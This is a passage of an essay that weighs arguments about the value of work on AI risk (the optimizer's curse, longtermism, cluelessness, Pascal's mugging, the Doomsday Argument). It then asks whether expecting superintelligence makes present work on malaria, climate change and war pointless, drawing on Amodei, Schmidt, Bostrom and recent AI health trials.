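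Choosing between many options makes overestimates more likely still. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because errors in its favour helped it to come first. If ten projects are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking project will seem, on average, to be worth about 1.5. A donor who picks the most impressive of many speculative causes should therefore expect it to be worth less than its estimate.

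A prior would correct for the optimizer's curse if anyone knew which prior to use. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) is sceptical of this solution. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. Karnofsky himself said he couldn't usefully state his prior for charities and relied partly on intuition.

His adjustment is right in principle, but nobody can calculate how large it should be for work on AI. It should be large when an estimate rests on a single chain of guesses, and smaller when several unrelated lines of evidence agree. In 2008 the case for worrying about superintelligence relied mostly on abstract argument. By 2026 researchers could also study real systems that write software and help with AI research. These systems are much better evidence that AI will become very capable than they are that any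 particular donation would make it safer.

### How long an influence lasts

The largest estimates of the value of work on AI include people who might live thousands or millions of years from now. Tarsney examines longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do, by asking whether our ability to predictably influence the future fades faster than the future's importance grows. The forecasting record gives some reason to think it does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political experts fell towards chance five years ahead, though it apparently stayed above it. Nobody has a good collection of forecasts made more than a century in advance.

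Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. The health programme saves about 333 lives, worth some 10,000 years of healthy life. For extinction, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

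Tarsney counts only benefits more than a thousand years away, and only until a later event cancels them. Humanity might die out anyway, or if humanity had died out earlier, another intelligent species might have taken its place. In either case, the donation makes no further difference.

If people stay on Earth, and each year of their survival is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, the donation adds 0.00012 healthy years for every year its effect lasts. To match the health programme, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. If people instead settle other stars, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the population keeps growing and the effect doesn't have to last nearly as long. The table gives the donation's value as a multiple of the health programme's.

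| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The donation is the better choice if the yearly chance is below about 0.000135 with space settlement, or 0.000000012 without it. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible but uncertain and the second extremely hard to meet.

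He then allows for uncertainty about which case is right. If you give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and also give a one-in-a-thousand chance to a cancelling rate of one in a million or less, the donation is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Longtermism passes his test with those probabilities, but only if you are willing to base the decision on very small probabilities. Whether you should is a separate dispute.

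Tarsney deliberately chose numbers unfavorable to longtermism, and the size of the reduction in risk matters as much as how long it lasts. One estimate he cites implies that $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten million, which is five million times his figure. The effect would then have to last only about 17 years, even if nobody ever left Earth. On that estimate, the fading of our influence hardly matters. The important question is whether $1 million would really reduce the risk by that much, which Karnofsky would also ask.

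The challenge also applies only to arguments that rely on the far future. A catastrophe within the next few decades would kill people who are already alive, and we can count those people without a theory about the centuries that follow.

### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

Tarsney assumes that the donation is at least more likely to help than to harm. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers whether anyone can know even that.

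If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a small delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Stopping therefore affects who will exist, and everything those people and their descendants do follows partly from it. These effects don't die away, and Greaves argues that they don't cancel out either. When you toss a coin, the gap between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow with more tosses, averaging about 8 after 100 and about 80 after 10,000. In the same way, the unforeseen effects of helping the lady will almost certainly outweigh the help itself, for better or worse.

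Greaves thinks this shouldn't affect what you do. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does, so the two stories don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between this simple cluelessness and a more complex kind fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

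The complex kind arises when there are serious arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population for generations, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Foreign aid may also make citizens less likely to demand proper healthcare from their own governments. Both effects could be larger than the direct benefit. Work on AI has the same problem, since research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more useful and bring more dangerous ones sooner.

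One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a safety project will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the evidence supports any probability of success from 40% to 60%. Its expected value is then anywhere from −2 to +2. A clinic that is certain to do 1 unit of good is better than the project at some of these probabilities and worse at others. Under the most permissive rule Greaves discusses, you may choose either.

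The clinic's value also becomes a range once its effects on population and politics are included, so we can't assume it is the safe choice. It was worth exactly 1 only because the example left those effects out. Cluelessness is therefore a reason for less confidence in any plan to do the most good, and it doesn't favour present-day aid unless there is a separate reason to ignore long-run effects.

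A participant in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the same argument would apply to ordinary self-interest, yet he still would not walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. His objection is good where experience quickly corrects mistakes, but less convincing for a project whose results nobody will see for a century.

### If the technology is ten years away

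| Reason for discounting | Weight left after 100 years | Weight left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, 1.5% a year (Nordhaus) | 22% | 86% |
| Extinction, 0.7% a year (Rees) | 50% | 93% |
| Work becoming irrelevant, 5% a year (illustrative) | 0.6% | 60% |
| All three together | 0.07% | 48% |

Someone who accepted all three rates could reasonably leave a technology a century away to later generations. If the technology were ten years away, they would lose only about half the value, which a moderately higher payoff could make up. Most of the change comes from the risk that today's work will become irrelevant, so a shorter timeline weakens Aaronson's argument about wrong goals the most.

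The discount for weak evidence doesn't shrink just because a technology is near. People can badly misunderstand a technology that is about to arrive, and Karnofsky's adjustment would then be as large as ever. But as the technology gets closer, people can test their ideas on machines that resemble the ones they are worried about. Tarsney's problem doesn't shrink much either, because predictably influencing the year 3000 is almost as hard if superintelligence arrives in 2036 as if it arrives in 2108. A nearer date also doesn't settle whether a given project helps or harms, though it does let people find some mistakes sooner.

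Usually nobody knows when a technology will arrive. For example, it might have a 10% chance of arriving in ten years and a 90% chance of taking a hundred. If work loses 5% of its relevance a year, the expected relevance of work done today is about 6.5%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the ten-year case. Someone who thinks AGI is probably a century away, but might come within a decade, should therefore choose work that would be useful within the decade.

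The long delay is still more plausible for molecular factories, unless superintelligence shortens it. If titotal is right that building a factory would take at least 60 years from 2023, technical work done now would keep only about 5% of its relevance by the time anyone built one.

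## Very small probabilities of very large outcomes

The three discount rates together leave only 0.07% of the value of work on a technology a century away, but if that value is large enough, what remains still exceeds the value of any other work. Some philosophers argue that even a sceptic about superintelligence should put speculative risks first, because the people who might live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now.

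### How many people there could be

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, he suggested, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ at most. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. On these figures, each century of delay in settling it would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer per second.

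That figure depends on the nanotechnology working and on a simulated person counting as a person. If ten billion ordinary people lived around each star instead, a second's delay would still lose more than 10¹³ lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total wellbeing, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1% of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

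The conclusion depends on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. For someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will be born anyway, extinction means a loss of about 40 years of life for each living person, which Bostrom placed "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On that view, Aaronson's mundane problems can be comparable in importance to extinction. Bostrom added that some people alive today might live to enjoy the benefits of settling space, so anyone who took that chance seriously would care about speed as well as safety.

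In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compared reducing extinction risk with giving out malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. The table shows what $100 achieves under three estimates of the number of future lives.

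| Expected future lives | Work on AI | Preventing pandemics | Detecting asteroids | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion lives | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

The restricted estimate assumes that people stay on Earth and survive for about a million years, which is typical for a mammal species. A one-in-a-billion chance that people will fill the solar system is enough to produce the low estimate.

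On the restricted estimate, bednets do better than asteroid detection, which has the best data, and slightly better than preventing pandemics. Only work on AI does better than bednets on every estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence that it is effective. Karnofsky's adjustment for weak evidence would reduce the figures for AI work the most.

### Pascal's mugging

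Bostrom later described a case that makes this kind of reasoning look foolish. An unarmed man stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal and asks for his wallet, promising to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. If he puts the chance of payment at one in a trillion, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value as long as the promised reward is worth more than a trillion times as much as the wallet. The man can make up for a lower probability by promising a larger reward.

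Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be true, the man gains nothing by exaggerating. This is a sensible reply to strangers, who can name any number they like, but a weaker one to Greaves and MacAskill, because their numbers come from the lifespans of species and stars.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a version without a trickster. You can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. Yet if you choose it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways in which their argument might fail.

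Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues for taking such gambles. He defines fanaticism as the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the benefit if its finite prize is large enough. He knows that most people find this absurd, but he points out that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. That is a good reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, though it isn't evidence that the view is true. Wilkinson's main argument for fanaticism is that rejecting it leads to problems.

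### What it costs to refuse the gamble

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is difficult to refuse very small chances of very large rewards. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and makes success only 0.1% less likely, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

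Any theory about such choices must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory recommends accepting every swap. A timid theory allows you to refuse one of them, however much the devil adds to the reward. Few people want to take the third option, because someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could trade C for B, B for A and then A for C, each time thinking they had improved their position.

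The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough, an idea that goes back to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century. If you ignored anything below one in a million, you would accept the devil's 13,808th swap but refuse the 13,809th, although it offers ten times as much for almost the same risk. By then you would already have traded a certain year of life for a roughly one-in-a-million chance. A threshold low enough to keep most ordinary precautions therefore still permits some very reckless choices.

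Many economists prefer to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point even a vastly bigger prize is hardly any better. Suppose a world with N billion happy lives has a value of N/(N + 100), which can never exceed 1. You can add 15 billion lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 1,000 billion. If nobody else ever lives, the certain option adds 0.130 and the gamble adds 0.091 on average. If 100 billion happy people have already lived, the certain option adds 0.035 and the gamble adds 0.042, so the gamble is better. Strangely, your decision today would depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt, even though you can't affect them. An equivalent limit on badness is even harder to believe, because it implies that beyond some point, more people suffering makes the world hardly any worse.

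Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, and so would judge every decision by how it affects the chance of an infinite outcome. Philosophers still disagree about which position is least bad. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the main arguments for recklessness, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended the argument about Egypt against objections from Russell and others.

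Every available theory has a consequence that almost nobody accepts, so it is reasonable to refuse the mugger without having settled which theory is right. For the same reason, it is rash to make a large decision that only a reckless theory would support.

### Why a dangerous century makes the future worth less

Thorstad instead disputes how large the outcome would be. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future people, and asks how long humanity would last if the risk of extinction is as high as many people who worry about it believe.

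Suppose every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity has the same probability r of dying out in each. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1−r)^i, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives

value of the future = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century plus the future after it, v + v(1−r)/r, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or

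value of the reduction = fv

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on r. When r is higher, removing that fraction is more likely to save humanity, but humanity also has a shorter expected future. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth only one century.

Future centuries might be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad also tries letting their value grow.

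| Risk per century | Value of the future, no growth | 10% cut this century, no growth | Same cut, value grows in proportion to time | Same cut, value grows with time squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth makes the cut more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut 45v.

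The model greatly lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the value of work on AI. If each century has ten billion people and a 20% total risk of extinction, preventing an extinction this century saves v/r, or 50 billion lives, compared with 10¹⁴ on their restricted estimate. Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 for $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives on average. Bednets would save 250,000 for the same money, so work on AI is twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good.

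The probability of an AI catastrophe still matters under Thorstad's result. If AI accounted for half of the 20%, and $1 billion still removed 1% of the risk from AI, that spending would save 50 million lives. This is far better than bednets, but not astronomical. The model counts against the claim that reducing the risk outweighs everything else, but it is quite compatible with the claim that doing so is a very good use of money.

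### If the danger passes

People who think the risk is high usually expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and become much safer if they survive this "time of perils". If so, survival is worth more, because a long and safe future may follow. The next table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries and then drops.

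| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk after it has to be extremely low. To reach even Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, humanity would have to last about 10,000 more centuries on average, which requires a risk of about 0.01% a century, 2,000 times lower than 20%.

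Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single community. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give their governments less than seven times as many people to protect. Another comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worries are about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, as equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

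He leaves out the argument that matters most for superintelligence, which is that a well-controlled superintelligence might keep humanity safe from all other dangers. If it could, the period of danger might last decades instead of centuries. But it would have to stay well controlled for a very long time, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes the assumption of constant risk. It quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Even a modest probability that risk will fall changes the result a good deal. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the 10% cut worth about 16v. A one in a hundred chance of a fall to one in a million would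 add another 160v. The value becomes astronomical again as you include still safer futures, but it increasingly depends on futures you think are unlikely.

### The Doomsday Argument

Aaronson's fourth reason for not worrying about the singularity was the Doomsday Argument, a general argument against expecting such a long future. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, explains it by analogy with fashion. If you have just taken up a new fashion, you shouldn't assume that you are among the first, since it is just as likely to be on its way out. Likewise, the argument goes, you shouldn't assume that you were born among the first humans.

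Ken Olum gives a numerical version in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you start by giving each an equal chance. If you think of yourself as a random person from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being number 60 billion is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. The first chance is a thousand times higher, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. Even someone who began 99% sure of the larger total would end up giving it only about a 9% chance.

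If the Doomsday Argument works, it also answers the argument from astronomical stakes. If the two totals are equally likely, the expected number of people is about 100 trillion. After the update, it is about 400 billion. Making the larger total even larger hardly changes this, because its probability falls in proportion. Pascal wanted to discount the mugger's promises in the same way.

One standard reply is that you were more likely to exist if more people exist. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so your existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. Your early birth then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which returns you to equal odds. But this reasoning also has the odd result that your existence alone would be overwhelming evidence for any theory in which the universe contains enough people, whatever astronomers found.

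If your existence favours theories with more people like you, that may not be good news. Hanson's *Very Bad News* reports an argument made by Katja Grace. We see no sign of civilisations spreading across the galaxy, so something probably stops most planets from producing one, either before they reach our stage or afterwards. Your existence would favour theories in which many planets reach our stage, and so in which the obstacle is still ahead of us.

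Another reply is that the argument's conclusion depends on which group you are a random member of. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* counts moments of experience instead of people and calculates that humanity has only about 200 years left. If the group contains only people who have heard of the Doomsday Argument, the argument may predict only that people will soon lose interest in it. In a related objection under *The Singularity Is Far*, Mitchell Porter argued that similar reasoning makes it extremely improbable that you are conscious at all, since unconscious things vastly outnumber conscious ones.

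Nobody has found an uncontroversial way to choose the group, so the figure of 1,000 to 1 is much less certain than the arithmetic behind it. Aaronson didn't rely on the figure, and wrote that after all the rebuttals and counter-rebuttals, what remained was "just a certain check on futurian optimism". He imagined civilisations that keep growing until they destroy themselves. If each generation is twice as large as the one before, about half of everyone who ever lives is born into the last. Most people would then live in a crowded world near its end, as we might.

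The Doomsday Argument is a reason to doubt that the future will hold 10²⁴ people, but a poor reason to neglect the risk of extinction. Someone persuaded by it should think early extinction more likely than before, though less would be lost if it happened.

### Where Pascal's objection stops

Pascal's mugging is a problem for anybody who acts on probabilities close to zero, but many forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred or higher. People take precautions against much smaller risks. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt.

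But the chance that a particular project will prevent a catastrophe differs from the chance of the catastrophe itself. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, ten times the cyclist's risk. A $10,000 donation towards that sum adds a chance of about one in ten billion. They accept that the objection may succeed against individual donors even if it fails against governments.

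But if everyone ignored probabilities below one in a billion, none of 100,000 such donors would have a reason to give, although together they could pay for the whole programme. Any threshold therefore makes more sense applied to the programme than to each donation. A donor still has to ask how much the programme would reduce the risk, and the figure of one in 100,000 is a guess. If the true figure were one in a trillion, Pascal's objection would apply to the whole $1 billion programme, however likely the catastrophe was.

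## Whether expecting a breakthrough makes present work on war, disease and climate pointless

Somebody who gives no weight to people living a million years from now may still think present work is pointless, for a simpler reason. If a superintelligence will soon cure malaria and replace fossil fuels more cheaply than people can, why struggle to do it first? Aaronson rejected this idea in the same sentence as his claim about probability. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

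1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. It will be able to solve problems such as war, disease and climate change, and people will use it for that.
3. Its solutions will reach the people who need them before present work would have helped.
4. Nothing that goes wrong in the meantime will be beyond repair.

If all four premises were true, most present effort would be wasted. But a person can be certain of the first and still reject the conclusion, as the best-known people who come close to making this argument do.

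### Who comes close to saying it

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the plainest version of this argument, as an objection a sceptic might make to its own case for preparing early. If superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, people can use it to solve their other problems. The sceptic concludes that only alignment needs preparation now. This is most plausible for problems that will arise only after superintelligence does. It is less plausible for malaria, which is already killing people and would kill more during any delay.

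Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument about disease. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He predicts that such an AI would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of human progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei thinks enough clever researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doesn't expect a hundredfold gain, because experiments take time and some depend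 on the results of others.

He is much more cautious about everything else. He expects AI to make limiting climate change far cheaper, but says that politics will still hinder this. He sees no strong reason to think AI will make peace more likely. Even for disease, he thinks only about half of the benefits might reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and only with a "huge effort" in global health, charity and politics. Stopping that work because of his forecast would remove one of the conditions the forecast depends on. In January 2026 he added in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the earlier essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers of AI.

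Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a similar bet on climate change in October 2024. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet both its climate goals and AI's demand for energy. According to ITPro, Schmidt answered that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because nobody had organised to do so, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he was also sure conservation would not be enough. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies.

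Schmidt opposed limits on AI, but that doesn't mean he thinks wind farms are pointless. Still, he is betting on a solution he can't describe. In July 2025, he said that nobody knows what superintelligence will bring, only that it is coming fast (Fortune, 2025).

The strongest case for relying on a breakthrough considers only people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everybody alive today will die without some medical revolution, so on many of his assumptions it is worth accepting even a high chance of catastrophe to get one. He warns that he has left out other important factors, including the case for minimising existential risk. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls racing ahead abhorrent.

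Even if Bostrom is right that we should develop superintelligence quickly, that is no reason to neglect war, disease and climate change in the meantime. The greater the benefits we expect from superintelligence, the more important it is that people survive until it arrives. Amodei guesses that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. If so, a three-year-old who dies of malaria shortly before the breakthrough loses nearly 150 years of life instead of 60 or 70.

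### When the benefit falls due

How much present work a breakthrough could make redundant depends on when that work pays off. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, and there is an even chance that it will come within m years. Then

chance that a benefit due in t years comes first = 2^(−t/m)

In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI in about eight years. General AI is a lower bar than superintelligence, but this estimate can serve as a fast forecast. A slow forecast could be an even chance by 2050, 24 years away. The yearly chance is then 8.3% on the fast forecast and 2.8% on the slow one.

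The breakthrough might also come but fail to help, because the problem is too hard, because people use the technology for something else, or because it never reaches the poor. If s is the chance that the breakthrough helps if it comes, and p is the result of the formula above, the probability that present work keeps its value is p + (1 − p)(1 − s). The last two columns use an s of 50% as an illustration.

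| Benefit due in | Comes first, fast forecast | Comes first, slow forecast | Still needed, fast forecast | Still needed, slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 84% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| 10 years | 42% | 75% | 71% | 87% |
| 44 years | 2% | 28% | 51% | 64% |

Even someone who expects superintelligent AI very soon has little reason to give up work that helps within a couple of years. Expecting a breakthrough is a much stronger reason to give up a project that will do nothing until 2070, particularly for someone sure that the breakthrough will succeed. Such a person should move effort from slow projects to quick ones but keep working on present problems.

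The table's figures also depend on a breakthrough helping everyone on the day it arrives. If its benefits take five years to spread, no breakthrough can replace work that helps people sooner than that. Under the fast forecast, work that takes ten years to help people would then have a 65% chance of doing so before a breakthrough's benefits reach them, up from 42%.

A constant yearly chance of a breakthrough is a simplification, because shortages of chips and electricity may slow AI after about 2032. If the breakthrough comes before then, work that takes ten years to produce results would be a little less safe than the table implies. If it doesn't, work that takes 44 years would be much safer.

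### Malaria, and medicine that has to be delivered

Most people who die of malaria are African children under five. An insecticide-treated bednet protects a child for two or three years, starting on the first night. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow and a cure took Amodei's five years to reach poor countries, a child born today would have lived through the most dangerous age without it.

Amodei has good reasons to think better science would make delivery easier. Patients need treatment each time they catch malaria, so a vaccine that works after one dose would be much easier to organise. Releasing mosquitoes with genes that wipe out their own species might need only a few centrally organised actions. But health workers still have to persuade people to accept such measures, and he worries that some will refuse.

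Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) makes the most detailed case for doubt. Neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but get less than 1% of medical research spending. AI could speed up the search for drugs against them, but unless incentives change, companies will keep using it on diseases whose patients can pay. A new tuberculosis test would still need trained staff and a working supply chain. Under repressive governments, AI may make surveillance cheaper than providing clinics. Automation in rich countries could also take away the factory jobs that have most reliably made poor countries richer.

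A commenter on *The Singularity Is Far* made the same point more bluntly in 2008. He predicted that when some people can live extremely long lives, many others will still lack indoor plumbing and live on $2 a day, because technology could already relieve much human misery and people don't use it for that. Another commenter replied that extreme poverty had been falling for decades, and thought that markets mattered more than either technology or goodwill. Even Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth would leave sub-Saharan Africa much poorer than the United States is now. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Ten years of growth at that rate, twice as fast as the most successful East Asian economies managed, would raise African income to about $12,400, a sixth of the American figure today.

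AI's benefits to patients so far are useful but much smaller than any of this. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers, and they had 44% fewer readings to do among the trial's first 80,000 women. Cancers that appear between screenings are a more important measure, because they suggest that the screening missed something. There were 1.55 of these per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial shows that AI can safely save radiologists time, but it has not yet shown that AI saves lives.

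Drug discovery is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a 12-week trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 patients on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

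The most relevant evidence for poor countries comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health and OpenAI tested an AI assistant that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The assistant also depended on a chain of clinics with staff, computers and medicine, which AI hadn't supplied.

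### Carbon that stays in the air

The fourth premise, that nothing will be beyond repair, matters most for climate change. Carbon dioxide causes most of its warming within about ten years of being emitted, and much of that warming lasts for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that every thousand billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, waiting eight years for a breakthrough would add about 0.14 °C, and waiting 24 years would add about 0.43 °C.

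A superintelligence might find a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but even at $100 a tonne, well below today's cost of direct air capture, removing eight years of emissions would cost $32 trillion. Cooling the planet also wouldn't bring back extinct species, and a melted ice sheet would take a very long time to regrow.

Schmidt has remarked that the world will miss its climate goals anyway. He is probably right, but that is a poor reason to stop cutting emissions, because each tonne does about as much damage above the target as below it. Aaronson partly agrees with Schmidt. He wrote in 2008 that better technology is the only plausible answer to the damage technology does. But people have already invented a lot of that technology, and installing solar panels now doesn't prevent anyone from inventing something better later.

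AI itself uses electricity. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts the optimism of Schmidt and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written of AI "fixing the climate", with the record of two companies that advertise their use of AI for sustainability. Google's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020. Data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their use to more than double by 2030. Schmidt is therefore right that constraining AI would not come close to solving climate change. But the growth in electricity use makes climate change harder to solve, and any help from AI has to make up for that.

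So far AI has done more to improve forecasts than to cut emissions. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based predictions of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, which helps them cope with the climate but doesn't reduce warming. Rethink Priorities notes that weather forecasts sent by ordinary text message had raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, so getting any decent forecast to farmers may matter as much as improving it. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI to steer 70 test flights away from air where planes leave heat-trapping vapour trails. The trails shrank by 54%, though the flights that changed height burned 2% more fuel. AI could probably cut emissions much more by running power grids, factories and buildings efficiently. But nobody has measured a fall in world emissions because of AI, and efficiency can backfire because people tend to use more of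 whatever becomes cheaper.

### War

The argument that a future breakthrough makes present work pointless is weakest for war, because enemies, unlike germs, change their strategy when they learn of one. Amodei observes that AI can help both sides of a conflict, and that better propaganda and surveillance are especially useful to dictators.

His own proposal shows how rivalry over AI could lead to war. He wants a coalition of democracies to take a clear lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that join. He hopes the adversaries would eventually see that they were better off accepting the same deal, but they might instead decide to fight before the lead became permanent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

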